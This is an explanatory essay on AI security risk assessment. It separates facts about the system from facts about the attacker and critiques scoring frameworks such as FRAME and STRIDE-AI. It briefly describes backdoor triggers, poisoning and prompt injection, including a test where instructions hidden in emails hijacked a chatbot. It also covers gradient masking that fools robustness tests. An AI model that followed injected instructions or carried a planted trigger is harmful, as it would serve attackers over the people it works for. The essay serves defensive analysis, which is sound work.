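# Separating the system from the attacker in AI security risk assessment

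## Which facts describe the system and which describe the attacker

An AI security risk assessment estimates how likely someone is to deliberately attack an AI system and how much harm would follow. Organisations use these assessments to decide which weaknesses to fix first and whether a system is fit to go into service. Some of the facts in an assessment describe the system: where outsiders can reach it, what damage a failure would do, and how well it withstands attack. Others describe potential attackers, including their knowledge and motives. Several of the most important facts describe both, and the main approaches to risk assessment differ in how they handle this overlap.

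### An invented example

For example, a bank might screen card payments for fraud with a machine-learning model trained on past payments. For each new payment, the model receives the amount, time and merchant, along with figures computed by the bank from the recent history of the card and the shop's terminal, and outputs a score. The bank blocks high-scoring payments and the cards used to make them, and passes a few doubtful cases to human investigators. Every week it retrains the model on recent payments, using labels from the investigators and from customers who complained. The investigators also have a language-model assistant that drafts a summary of each case file, including any text the merchant supplied.

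Real detectors are built in much the same way. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes a mix of hand-written rules and machine learning that uses payment details and figures from card and terminal history.

Suppose the bank's security team lists everything that bears on the risk. Some of the facts seem to describe the system: anyone with a card number can submit a payment, the payer learns at once whether it went through, the model's internal settings never leave the bank's servers, and no card can spend more than €3,000 a day. The team also lists facts that seem to describe the attacker: organised groups buy stolen card numbers in bulk, some of them plant malware on customers' phones, and they want money quickly and will go elsewhere if a scheme stops paying.

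### Terms for the system

An asset is anything the organisation values. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, written by the US standards agency NIST for federal bodies, includes intangible assets such as reputation. The bank's assets are its money, its customers' records, its good name and the model itself. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) divides a working system more finely, into fifteen assets, including the store of raw data, the labelling process and the component that monitors the model's performance.

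A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. It may be in the software, in the organisation's procedures or, with machine learning, in how a trained model responds to inputs designed to mislead it. A threat is a circumstance or event that could do harm through the system. NIST's definition includes storms and honest mistakes, but the threats considered here are deliberate attacks.

The attack surface is the set of points at which someone outside the system's trusted parts can observe or influence it. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, trace it along the path the data takes, from collection through processing and the model to the action that follows from the output, and include the gathering of training data as another way in. For the bank, the attack surface includes shop terminals and the online checkout, but also the complaints process, which supplies labels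 for next week's training, and the free-text box in which merchants explain a disputed sale. An exposed part of the system is not necessarily weak. CyBOK's *Risk Management Governance*, part of a reference work on cyber security, separates the aspects of a system that are open to attackers from the attributes of those aspects that an attacker could target. Anyone can reach the checkout, for example, but the model behind it may still be hard to fool.

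Impact is the harm to the bank or its customers if an attack succeeds. Robustness is how well the system keeps behaving correctly when someone is trying to make it fail. Ordinary accuracy tests do not measure robustness because they use payments that nobody designed to fool the model.

### Terms for the attacker

A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, capability and goals. Papernot and colleagues argue that the security of any system can only be measured against a threat model. Their example is a program that detects intrusions on a computer network. An insider may have the detection model, while an eavesdropper has only recordings of the traffic. The attack surface is the same for both, but the insider is a much stronger attacker.

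White-box attacks assume full knowledge of the model's internals, grey-box attacks assume partial knowledge, and black-box attacks assume almost none. *FRAUDability* (2023), which presents an attack on a fraud detector, lists what an attacker might know as θ = (D, X, f, w): the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker has all four. The paper's own attack is grey-box, because the attacker knows X and f but lacks the bank's data. The attacker therefore collects a substitute dataset D′, trains a stand-in detector on it, and uses that detector's parameters w′ as an estimate of the real ones. Lunghi and colleagues assume a fraudster who knows less. This fraudster knows roughly how such systems compute features, but not the parameters or the history figures for the card being used. They grant that a skilled person could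 find out almost anything, through malware or by deceiving staff, but argue that few could do it often enough to threaten the payment system as a whole.

Capability is what the attacker can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive models. They include control over part of the training data, control over the inputs at the time of use, and query access, which is the ability to submit inputs and receive the model's answers.

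Security engineers group attackers' goals under three standard headings. An attack on confidentiality exposes the model or the data behind it, as when someone extracts customer records. An attack on integrity makes the system produce outputs the attacker wants, such as approval of a fraudulent payment. An attack on availability stops the system from doing its job, for instance by making it reject so many honest payments that customers cannot use their cards. These headings describe what happens to the system but don't specify the attacker's motive. A fraudster who attacks integrity, for example, wants money, and therefore wants as many payments as possible to go through before the bank blocks the cards.

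Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, sort the known attacks into eleven types, some with subtypes. The bank might meet these:

- In evasion, the fraudster chooses the amount, time and merchant of a payment so that the trained model passes it as genuine.
- Poisoning means tampering with the training data, for example by getting frauds into next week's data under the label "genuine".
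- A backdoor is a hidden trigger that the attacker plants in the model, such as an odd amount of cents that makes it approve any payment.
- Model stealing, or model extraction, is the use of a model's answers to build a copy of it.
- With membership inference, the attacker works out from the model's answers whether a particular person's records were in the training data.
- Prompt injection places instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the investigators' assistant follows a dishonest merchant instead of the investigator.

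According to *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023), evasion is the main worry for fraud detectors. Poisoning is very hard because outsiders usually cannot access the training set, and because even many fraudsters working in parallel could hardly add enough payments to shift a model that learns from a huge daily volume. The second reason mixes a fact about the system, the bank's payment volume, with a fact about the attacker, how many payments the fraudsters can make.

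### The basic formula

NIST treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and splits likelihood in two: the chance that someone starts an attack, and the chance that the attack, once started, does harm. The guide leaves open how to combine the values. The usual way is to multiply:

risk = probability of attack × probability of success given an attack × harm

The probabilities need a time frame, since an attack that is unlikely this month may be close to certain over ten years. Suppose the bank's team puts the chance of a serious campaign against the detector in the coming year at 40%, its chance of success at 25%, and the loss if it succeeds at €2 million. The risk is 0.4 × 0.25 × €2,000,000, or €200,000 a year. If a better model would cut the success rate to 10% without changing the other two terms, the risk would fall to €80,000 a year, and the team could justify spending up to €120,000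 a year on that model.

The probability of attack seems to describe the attacker, because it depends on what attackers want and whom they target. The middle term looks like a measure of robustness, and so a fact about the system. Harm depends on what the bank has to lose.

### Facts that belong to both sides

Query access describes both what the system permits and what the attacker can do, so it doesn't fit in either category alone. Vassilev and colleagues list it as a capability of the attacker, as do Bitton and colleagues, who distinguish an attacker who receives the model's scores from one who receives only its decisions. But the bank decides whether a payer gets a score, a yes or no, or a delayed answer. Factors of this kind are relational, meaning that an assessor can't assign them a value without specifying both a system and an attacker.

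An attacker's knowledge is often relational too, because it depends partly on how the system is deployed. Papernot and colleagues point out that companies compress models and install them on smartphones, where an attacker may be able to take the software apart and recover the model's internals. If the bank moved its detector from its own servers into its phone app, some black-box attackers would become white-box attackers without learning any new skills.

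Even the word "vulnerability" can mix facts about the system with facts about the attacker. *Ontological Analysis and Redesign of Risk Modeling in ArchiMate* (2018), a study of a notation for describing organisations, records two definitions in use: a weakness that lets an attacker threaten an asset's value, and the probability that the asset will fail to resist an attacker's actions. Nobody can quantify that probability without specifying the attacker. The same problem occurs in questionnaires about the system alone. In *FRAME* (2025), a scoring framework, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai have system owners answer security questions with one chosen attacker in mind.

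The overlap matters most for the arithmetic in the success term, for which Lunghi and colleagues have relevant measurements. They generated artificial card payments and trained two fraud detectors on them, a random forest (which takes a vote among many decision trees) and a neural network. On ordinary test data, the forest caught 82% of frauds and the network 81%. The researchers then attacked both with a program that composes payments and learns by trial and error which ones get through. In one setting, the program could set every feature of a payment. In another, it had no access to the figures from customer and terminal history and no control over them. The table gives the share of its first 4,000 payments that got past each detector.

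| Detector | Attacker sets every feature | History figures unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 75% | 28% |
| Neural network | 89% | 97% |

Without the history figures, the attacker's success fell by more than half against the random forest but did not fall against the neural network. If success were the product of a score for the system and a score for the attacker, the second column would be the same fraction of the first in both rows, but it is about 0.37 for the random forest and 1.09 for the neural network. Over the first 300 payments, the random forest let through 15% when the program set every feature and 24% when it did not, probably because a program with more features to set has more to learn. The comparison therefore also depends on how many cards the fraudster holds before the bank blocks them. The detectors were simplified and the data artificial, with equal numbers of frauds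 and genuine payments, so the percentages would not carry over to a real bank. The gap between the detectors is large, though, and was there from the start. With the history figures unknown, the neural network let through 80% of the first 300 payments.

The bank's 25% also depends on the mix of attackers. Suppose one campaign in five comes from a group whose malware can read customers' payment histories, and that such groups succeed 85% of the time, against 10% for everyone else. The average is 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.25. If that malware becomes cheap and half of all campaigns use it, the average rises to 0.475 and the risk to €380,000 a year. The term that seemed to measure the bank's robustness has nearly doubled without the bank changing anything.

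The outer terms, the probability of attack and the loss, also depend on both the system and the attacker. The loss from a successful fraud depends on the bank's spending limit and on how many cards the group has. Someone who wants to embarrass the bank by getting honest payments blocked can do harm that the spending limit does not cap. The probability of attack depends partly on what there is to steal and how well the bank guards it, because attackers change target or method when they meet safeguards, which NIST calls threat shifting.

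There are five main views on how to handle the system and the attacker. One is to score each separately and multiply the scores, accepting some overlap in order to get a usable ranking. Another is to assume a capable, well-informed attacker and test the system against that attacker, so that the result does not depend on guesses about who will attack. People who find that assumption wasteful start from the attackers a system is likely to meet and concentrate on the weaknesses those attackers would use. A fourth view is to leave out the probability of attack and rate the system by the strongest class of attacker it can withstand. The last is to treat attack and defence as responses to each other, so that an estimate for one side is incomplete until it allows for the other side's response.

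## Scoring each side and multiplying

The most direct way to use the basic formula is to give each factor a number and multiply the numbers. Supporters argue that a rough score with visible parts is more useful than an expert opinion that nobody can break down.

If two people at the bank disagree about the €200,000 a year figure, they can check whether they differ on the number of campaigns, the success rate or the loss. NIST recommends making the factors and scales explicit and giving a reason for each value. Different experts are then more likely to reach the same result from the same data, and the organisation can repeat the assessment later and look for a trend. The team can also use the factors to decide what to change. Halving either the success rate or the loss halves the product, so the team can choose between a better model and a lower spending limit by comparing their costs.

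Multiplication also accounts for necessary conditions, because a zero for any factor makes the whole score zero. An attacker who can't get a single record into the training data can't poison it, however much damage poisoning would do. A ranking needs less accuracy than an estimate in euros. If the team overrates attackers' skill by the same proportion for every attack, all the scores are too high but their order doesn't change. People who know their own system can also supply many of the inputs without having studied attacks on machine learning.

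### From general security to machine learning

NIST first issued its risk assessment guide in 2002 and replaced it with the current version in September 2012. Under the guide, the assessor bases the likelihood of a deliberate attack on the attacker's capability, intent and targeting, but has to choose how to combine them mathematically.

A framework called FAIR, short for Factor Analysis of Information Risk, spells the arithmetic out. It is set out in The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, a standard from an industry consortium. In FAIR, risk depends on how often losses occur and how large they are. The frequency breaks down like this:

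loss events per year = contacts per year × probability of action × vulnerability

A contact occurs when an attacker comes across the asset, by chance or on purpose. The probability of action depends on what the attacker expects to gain, how much effort the attack would take and the risk of getting caught. Vulnerability is the probability that the attacker's capability exceeds the "resistance strength" of the controls. An organisation with good records can estimate vulnerability by dividing successful attacks by attempts. Otherwise, it has to estimate capability and resistance strength separately and compare them.

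FAIR measures both as percentiles of the attacker population. Suppose the bank's controls have a resistance strength at the 80th percentile, so they stop 80% of all attackers. If the bank faces typical attackers, its vulnerability is 20%. If its attackers are spread evenly between the 70th and 95th percentiles, 15 of those 25 percentiles are above the bank's level, so its vulnerability is 60%. With two contacts a year and a 20% chance of action each time, the bank should expect 0.08 successful campaigns a year in the first case and 0.24 in the second.

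Vulnerability in FAIR is therefore explicitly a comparison between the system and the attacker. Resistance strength, however, is meant to describe the controls alone. The Open Group compares it to the rated strength of a rope, which stays the same whatever weight hangs from it, but concedes that security has no equally well-defined unit of force. Percentiles are a poor substitute because the population of attackers can change. If the fraudsters' malware in the earlier example became cheap, the rated strength of the bank's controls would fall too.

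The Open Group also objects to planning only for the worst case. The most capable attackers are a small part of any group, so an assessor who considers only them shows what could happen, when managers need to know how likely it is. The standard treats its factors as independent, which is doubtful when attackers respond to defences.

Early work on machine learning concentrated on the system. In *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020) proposed scoring an organisation's data, models and security controls, weighted by importance, to get separate results for confidentiality, integrity and availability. They left out a more careful method, in which assessors compare factors two at a time, because it would have required too many answers. The attacker's motive, goal and skill appear among the background questions but do not affect the score.

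In 2021, Bitton and colleagues included the attacker in the score. They describe each attack by the access and knowledge it requires, with eleven kinds of access ranging from control of a sensor to control of the whole training pipeline. Eight experts compared attributes in pairs on a nine-point scale. For example, they judged whether it is harder for an attacker to get data resembling the training set or to manipulate what a sensor records. The experts' agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which counts as strong.

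The experts gave more weight to what an attacker needs to carry out an attack than to the attack's impact or success rate. The most severe attacks by this measure were evasion and model stealing by attackers who see only the model's answers. Poisoning scored low despite its impact because the attacker needs write access to the training data. These results are the opinions of eight specialists in 2021, and their agreement does not show that they were right.

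Bitton and colleagues calculate severity as a weighted average instead of a product, which gives harmful but infeasible attacks a higher score. If harm and feasibility are the only factors and have equal weight, an attack that would do the greatest possible harm but that nobody can carry out scores 0.5 out of 1 as an average and zero as a product.

They also extended MulVAL, a program that takes facts about a network and works out which sequences of steps an attacker could take. The extension adds facts about machine learning, such as which dataset trains which model. If someone could break into the server that holds the bank's training data, the program could trace a path from there to the fraud model on another machine, which a list of separate attack scores would not show.

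### How FRAME calculates a score

FRAME, which Shapira and colleagues published in August 2025, is the most complete version of this approach for machine learning. Someone who knows the system fills in a questionnaire, and software uses the answers to produce a list of attacks on that system by one named attacker, each scored from 0 to 10.

The questionnaire has 33 questions. Eleven are about impact, such as how serious it would be if an attacker could cause wrong outputs for chosen inputs. Eighteen are about the conditions for an attack, and four are about the type of system. The questions about conditions mix facts about the system, such as how often the owner retrains the model, with facts that are partly about the attacker, such as how much the attacker knows about the model's design. A language model rewrites the questions to suit the system, and the software converts the answers on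 impact and conditions to numbers between 0 and 1.

Shapira and colleagues' most fully described case is a shopping site where a model scores buyers' reviews and the highest-scoring reviews appear first. The attacker can post reviews by posing as a genuine buyer. One possible attack is evasion by trial and error, in which the attacker posts many versions of a review, sees where each one appears in the list and keeps adjusting. The owners' answers are confidential, so the inputs in the calculation below are invented.

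**Feasibility.** FRAME has a fixed list of the factors that each attack depends on. This attack depends on how easily the attacker can submit reviews, how much feedback the attacker gets, how well the site checks incoming reviews, and whether people designed the model's input features by hand. Each factor is scored so that a higher number means better conditions for the attacker. Multiplying the scores of 1.0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 gives 0.2.

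**Scaling.** The software takes the logarithm of this product and rescales it against all the other attacks on the list:

scaled feasibility = (log(F + ε) − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Here F is the product, and ε is a tiny number that prevents the software from taking the logarithm of zero. "Lowest" and "highest" are the smallest and largest logarithms across all attacks on this system. If the products range from 0.0004 to 0.4, a product of 0.2 becomes 0.9.

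**Success rate.** The software looks up how often similar attacks succeeded in published papers. If there are exact matches for the type of attack and system, it uses only those. Otherwise, it relaxes the criteria step by step and gives closer matches more weight. Suppose the result is 80%.

The **likelihood** is the scaled feasibility times the success rate, or 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Some attacks can be carried out digitally or by physical means, such as altering a road sign in front of a camera. For these, the software calculates a likelihood for each route and combines the two as 1 − (1 − digital) × (1 − physical). A fake review has only the digital route, so its likelihood stays at 0.72.

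If the impact score is 0.75, the final score is 0.72 × 0.75 × 10 = 5.4. A few fixed rules override this calculation. For example, an attack that needs the model's numerical scores gets zero if users see only the model's decisions.

For the real review system, Shapira and colleagues report a score of 5.984 for evasion by trial and error. Next, at 5.593, is evasion with a stand-in model, which the attacker trains on reviews copied from the site and uses to prepare fake ones. Two attacks that slow the system down follow. In one, with a score of 2.849, the attacker times how long reviews take to appear and looks for wording that causes delays. The other, at 2.737, uses a stand-in model to find such wording. Model stealing is fifth, at 2.682. (A chart in the paper attaches some of these scores to the wrong attacks, but the text and a later chart agree on the order given here.)

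### Problems in the arithmetic

The impact formula is wrong as printed. Shapira and colleagues write that the impact score rises with the number of harms an attack causes and with their severity. But their equation subtracts each harm's severity from 1 and multiplies the results, so the score falls as severity rises. In the invented example, a severity of 0.75 would give an impact score of 0.25 and a final score of 1.8. At the maximum severity of 1, the final score would be zero.

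The authors probably meant 1 minus that product, the form they use to combine digital and physical attacks. With severities of 0.75 and 0.5, this gives 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, higher than for either harm alone. Their software may well use the correct formula, since the attacks that the site's owners considered most serious ranked highest. But anyone who rebuilds FRAME from the paper will get rankings that favour harmless attacks.

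A more basic problem is that the scaling measures each attack only against the others on the same list. Suppose the site starts requiring proof of purchase, which makes every attack ten times less feasible. The product for trial-and-error evasion falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and the range for all attacks now runs from 0.00004 to 0.04. If ε is small enough to ignore, the scaled feasibility of trial-and-error evasion is still 0.9 and its final score is still 5.4. The other scores also stay the same, even though every attack has become much harder.

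The same thing happens when the attacker changes. If an employee found every attack ten times easier than an outsider did, the attacks would get the same scores for both. FRAME can therefore rank the attacks open to one attacker, but it can't show which attacker is more dangerous or which system is more exposed. Shapira and colleagues nevertheless suggest merging the results for several models into one list ordered by severity. They also attribute a satellite system's higher scores, which reach 7.389, to how much it depends on working in real time. Part of that difference may be real, because FRAME doesn't rescale impact or success rates in the same way, but the scores don't show how much.

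The logarithm also reduces the effect of each factor on the score. If the site hid most of the feedback from attackers and that answer fell from 0.5 to 0.1, feasibility would fall to a fifth. With the original range unchanged, the final score would fall only from 5.4 to 4.0. The score still shows an improvement, but the team can't compare it with the cost of the defence the way the bank compared its figures in euros.

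The number of factors affects the result too. Four factors at 0.8 each multiply to 0.41, while nine multiply to 0.13. Some of this difference is reasonable, since an attack with more requirements is harder to carry out. But if the designers split one question into two that get similar answers, every attack that depends on it looks less feasible. Poisoning attacks have some of the longest lists of factors in FRAME, so their scores are especially sensitive to how the designers divided the questions.

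Shapira and colleagues make a third error when they update the scores after adversarial retraining, a defence that trains the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them. They multiply the old score by the attack's success rate against retrained models, which is 30% in the review case. But the old score already includes the success rate against the original model. If an attack's success rate falls from 60% to 30%, its score should fall by half, but this update reduces it by 70%.

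The table compares the published update with one that replaces the old success rate. The corrected scores are ranges because they depend on the old rate. If that rate was 100%, the published update is right. The upper limit is 3.0 because an attack that succeeds 30% of the time can't score higher, even with maximum feasibility and impact.

| Attack on the review system | Original score | Published score after retraining | Corrected score after retraining |
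|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion by trial and error | 5.984 | 1.795 | 1.795 to 3.0 |
| Evasion with a stand-in model | 5.593 | 1.678 | 1.678 to 3.0 |
| Slowing the system, using timings | 2.849 | 2.849 | 2.849 |
| Slowing the system, with a stand-in model | 2.737 | 2.737 | 2.737 |
| Model stealing | 2.682 | 2.682 | 2.682 |

The published update moves both evasion attacks to the bottom of the top five, although they might still belong at the top after the correction. Trial-and-error evasion would stay first if its original success rate was below about 63%. The owners said that fake rankings worried them more than delays, which users or administrators would soon notice. But an owner who trusted the published update might move money from preventing fake rankings to preventing delays.

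All three errors are easy to correct, and they could be found only because Shapira and colleagues published their equations. To that extent, the errors support the argument for transparency.

### How well the evidence supports FRAME

The success rates come from papers published since 2010 in leading journals and conferences. A language model extracted the details, and the researchers checked 50 records by hand and found an average accuracy of 0.8. With 50 records, the true average could be about 0.1 higher or lower. The average also doesn't show which details were wrong, and a mistake in a success rate matters more than a mistake in a title.

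The papers are also a lopsided sample, with 56% of them on computer vision. Among the records on language processing, 94% concern integrity and most of the rest concern privacy. The success rates for slowing down the review system, which processes text, therefore probably came mainly from other kinds of system. Researchers are more likely to publish attacks that worked, which would push the rates up.

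Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working systems: the review model, a malware filter for email, a controller for mobile network traffic, a ranker of image quality, a satellite communication system and a classifier of product relevance. Developers and researchers who worked with each system filled in the questionnaire. When asked, the same people agreed in all six cases that the top-ranked attacks were the most serious.

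Three specialists in attacks on machine learning also rated the results. They gave FRAME an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy. For the individual attacks in the top five, they gave averages of 9.2 for the accuracy of the score and 8.9 for relevance.

These ratings are weaker evidence than they look. The specialists saw FRAME's ranking before they judged it, so it may have influenced them. They also discussed each case and filled in one questionnaire together, so there are six overall ratings, not eighteen independent ones. Nobody asked them to rank the attacks without seeing the output, or compared FRAME with a simpler method such as a short checklist. The study shows that specialists found the lists plausible, which is useful for a tool meant for people without their training, but it doesn't test whether the scores predict attacks.

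The specialists did find one gap, which is that none of the 33 questions directly covers how many queries an attack needs. They suggested adding one, since monitoring may catch an attacker who sends a great many. The fraud simulations by Lunghi and colleagues support this suggestion. The attacker that could set every feature did far better against the random forest over thousands of payments than over the first few hundred, so it is much less of a threat if the bank stops it early.

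### Simpler scales and a ratio for defences

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, May 2026) takes a much simpler approach. An assessor rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two ratings. A likelihood of 1 means the attack needs substantial resources and has no public tools, while 5 means automated tools let almost anyone try it. Scores of 20 or more are critical, 12 to 19 high, 6 to 11 medium, and 5 or less low.

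A team can learn this scale in minutes, but the numbers are labels for ordered categories. Multiplying them assumes that a likelihood of 4 is twice a likelihood of 2, and nothing in the definitions supports that. The results can also be odd. The paper's example of an attack with a likelihood of 1 is tampering with a model's internal weights. If that attack bypassed all of the model's safety measures, it would have an impact of 5 and a score of 5, which counts as low risk. An attack that anyone could carry out but that barely reduced the quality of the answers would get the same score.

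Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their method on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They tried 50 attack prompts three times each, and 80% of the attempts succeeded. Some used prompt injection, with instructions split up and hidden in an ordinary-looking email. The assessors rated the likelihood at 4 and the impact at 5, for a critical score of 20. They then removed formatting from retrieved documents and marked the emails clearly as outside text. The success rate fell to 15%, and they lowered the likelihood to 2, for a medium score of 10. (Some of the reported rates must be rounded, since one of them, 85% of 30 attempts, would be 25.5 attempts.)

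The lower rating makes sense, but it doesn't follow from the scale. The authors define likelihood by the tools and expertise that an attack requires, and prompt injection tools were as easy to get after the repair as before it. The repair made the chatbot more robust, but the scale doesn't rate robustness separately, so the assessors included it in the likelihood. Another team might have left the likelihood at 4 and reported no improvement. The authors acknowledge that scores depend heavily on the assessor's judgement, and they haven't yet tested whether different assessors agree.

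FRIESA-K, from July 2026, gives defences a term of their own. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, designed it for robots and for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. They define the risk that remains after defences as:

risk = (frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification) / K

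Reachability is how exposed the system is along a particular path of attack, and amplification is how far the damage spreads. K measures the defences. It is the probability of a catastrophe within a fixed period without them, divided by the probability with them. A K of 2 means the defences halve the chance of catastrophe, and a K of 1 means they make no difference. K is calculated from a model in which the system moves between states such as "compromised", "detected", "contained" and "catastrophic", with a rate for each move.

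In one example, false sensor readings delay a warehouse robot's decision to stop, and the robot moves dangerously. The probability of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds is 0.506 with the robot's defences, and K is 1.527, so the probability without them would be about 0.77. In the other, a corrupted record misleads a bank's agent for loan documents. The defences reduce the probability of catastrophe from about 0.30 to 0.223, and K is 1.339.

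A ratio of this kind accounts for a defence better than a lower rating from an assessor does, because another team can check both probabilities. It would also have prevented the error in FRAME's retraining update, because dividing the old score by the ratio of the old success rate to the new one replaces the old rate with the new one. But K still depends on the attacker, because a faster attacker gives the defences less time to detect and contain an attack.

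FRIESA-K's weakness is its inputs. The final scores, 2,563,283 for the robot and 966,412 for the bank's agent, have no units. Karim and colleagues say the scores are useful only for comparison, and they list the assumption that the factors are independent as a limitation. The scores also vary widely with the inputs: in 5,000 simulated runs, the robot's score averaged about 2.6 million but exceeded 6.7 million in one run in twenty. Even the comparison between the two systems adds little, because the robot's score is 2.65 times the agent's and the default values that Karim and colleagues chose for severity and amplification already differ by a factor of 2.64.

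## Assuming a capable attacker and testing the system

To multiply scores, an assessor has to estimate what attackers want and how skilled they are. Many security researchers prefer to leave those estimates out. They assume an attacker who understands the system and has plenty of time and computing power, and they test whether the system still behaves correctly.

Assessors assume a capable attacker partly because intentions are hard to observe. The bank sees only payments, and a fraudulent one that gets past the detector looks genuine until the customer complains. A group that has never tried to defraud the bank leaves no record in its data.

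Attackers' knowledge is just as hard to estimate, because secrets leak. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering as ways an enemy can learn a secret design. At the bank, a contractor might describe the detector to a friend, or a fraudster might work out its rules by seeing which payments fail.

A defence that depends on attackers' ignorance can quickly stop working. Suppose a bank starts blocking cards used for a payment of under €5, because thieves usually test stolen cards this way. The rule may catch most fraudsters in its first month. Once one group works out the rule and tells the others, it catches almost nobody, even though the bank has changed nothing. Testing the rule against people who didn't know about it would not have revealed this weakness.

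### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second requires that a cipher system stay secure even if the enemy steals it. Only the key has to stay secret, and users can change it whenever they like. Cryptographers still follow this rule, which they call Kerckhoffs's principle. It allows designers to keep a design secret, but not to rely on that secrecy for protection.

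One objection to assuming that attackers know the system is that real attackers often don't. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (Shannon, 1949) gives two replies. The first is that if an enemy can't tell which of several ciphers is in use, the analyst can treat the choice of cipher as part of the key and give each possibility a probability. The attacker's uncertainty then still counts as protection, but the analyst has to state how much of it there is. The second is that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because designers must expect the enemy to learn the system eventually.

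Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) applied the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. Random noise that the system draws afresh for each input meets both conditions, but a fixed set of random numbers added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can subtract the expected output from the observed one to recover the secret.

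The trained parameters of the bank's fraud model are a poor key by this standard. The bank replaces them every week, but a model trained on nearly the same payments will probably make similar mistakes. An attacker can also approximate them with a stand-in model, as in *FRAUDability*. A tester who follows Kerckhoffs's principle therefore gives the attacker the model. If the model withstands these white-box attacks, it also withstands attackers who know less, whereas withstanding black-box attacks doesn't show that it would withstand attackers who know more.

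### Adaptive attacks

Ordinary testing is bad at finding the failures an attacker would exploit. Papernot and colleagues point out that accuracy is an average over data like the training data, so a model can score well and still be wrong across whole regions that ordinary inputs rarely reach. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker searches for failures instead of choosing inputs at random, so the tester has to search for them too.

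Many search methods follow the gradient, which shows how the model's output responds to a small change in each part of the input. If a defence rounds every input before it reaches the model, tiny changes have no effect, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. Inputs that fool the model still exist, but a gradient-based search can't find them, so the defence looks excellent. Researchers call this gradient masking. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), seven defences at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on it.

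An attacker who knows about the rounding can get past it with a simple adaptive attack, which computes the gradient of the model without the rounding step. Carlini and colleagues regard adaptive attacks as the most important part of any test, and consider withstanding an attacker who doesn't know about the defence a bare minimum.

This advice is easier to accept than to follow. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences published at leading conferences, even though the designers had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each must be carefully tailored to its target. The result of a worst-case test therefore depends partly on the testers' skill and effort.

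### Trying to measure robustness without an attack

In principle, a measure of robustness need not depend on the tester's skill. One common definition, which Carlini and colleagues give, is a worst-case loss:

worst-case loss = average over inputs x of [ the largest L(f(x′), y) for any x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ]

Here f is the model, y is the correct answer, and L measures how wrong the model's answer is. D is the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′, and ε is the limit on that distance. The maximum is over all permitted changes, including those that no known attack would find.

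For most models, however, nobody can calculate the largest value exactly. An attack finds some harmful changes, and there may be worse ones. This is why a measured success rate is only a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve. If testers fool the model on 30% of a set of inputs, the best attacker under the same rules can fool it on at least 30% of them, and possibly on all of them. (This assumes that the testers counted their successes correctly.)

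Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, objected that attack results mix up the robustness of a network with the strength of the attack. They proposed a score called CLEVER, which needs no attack. It rests on the fact that a classifier gives every class a score and picks the highest. If the lead of the top class over its rivals can shrink only so fast, small changes to the input can't reverse the order:

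safe distance = smallest value, over all rival classes, of (lead over the rival ÷ steepest slope of that lead nearby)

With a lead of 2 and a steepest slope of 4, no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the answer. This holds if no slope in the neighbourhood is steeper than 4. Finding the steepest slope in a large network is impractical, so CLEVER measures slopes at random nearby points and estimates the maximum with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Its scores broadly agreed with the results of strong attacks.

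Three months later, Goodfellow (2018) replied in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a rounding step in front of a fragile network. Rounding makes the function flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps between the flat parts. The random points CLEVER samples therefore nearly always land where the slope is zero, and it rates the network as highly robust. But rounding to 255 steps hardly changes an ordinary digital image, so the network is as easy to fool as before.

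Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in October 2018, in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, that the score was for designers who know how their network processes inputs. They calculated slopes as though the rounding step weren't there. They tested this on 100 photographs with a 121-layer network, rounding each colour value to one of eight levels (3 bits). The average score against the second most likely class was 0.102 with rounding and 0.142 without, so rounding no longer made the network look stronger.

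This correction deals with the staircase but only partly answers Goodfellow's complaint. He had already granted that a user who knows what is hiding the slopes might get a reasonable estimate, but he was concerned about the user who doesn't know and gets a good score with no warning. To apply the correction, an evaluator has to study the defence and adapt to it, much as an attacker would. Even without masking, there is a wide gap between the scores and the changes an attack needs. On one small network, the average score for the least likely class was 0.057, while the changes that a strong attack needed averaged 0.310.

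### A guarantee within a fixed distance

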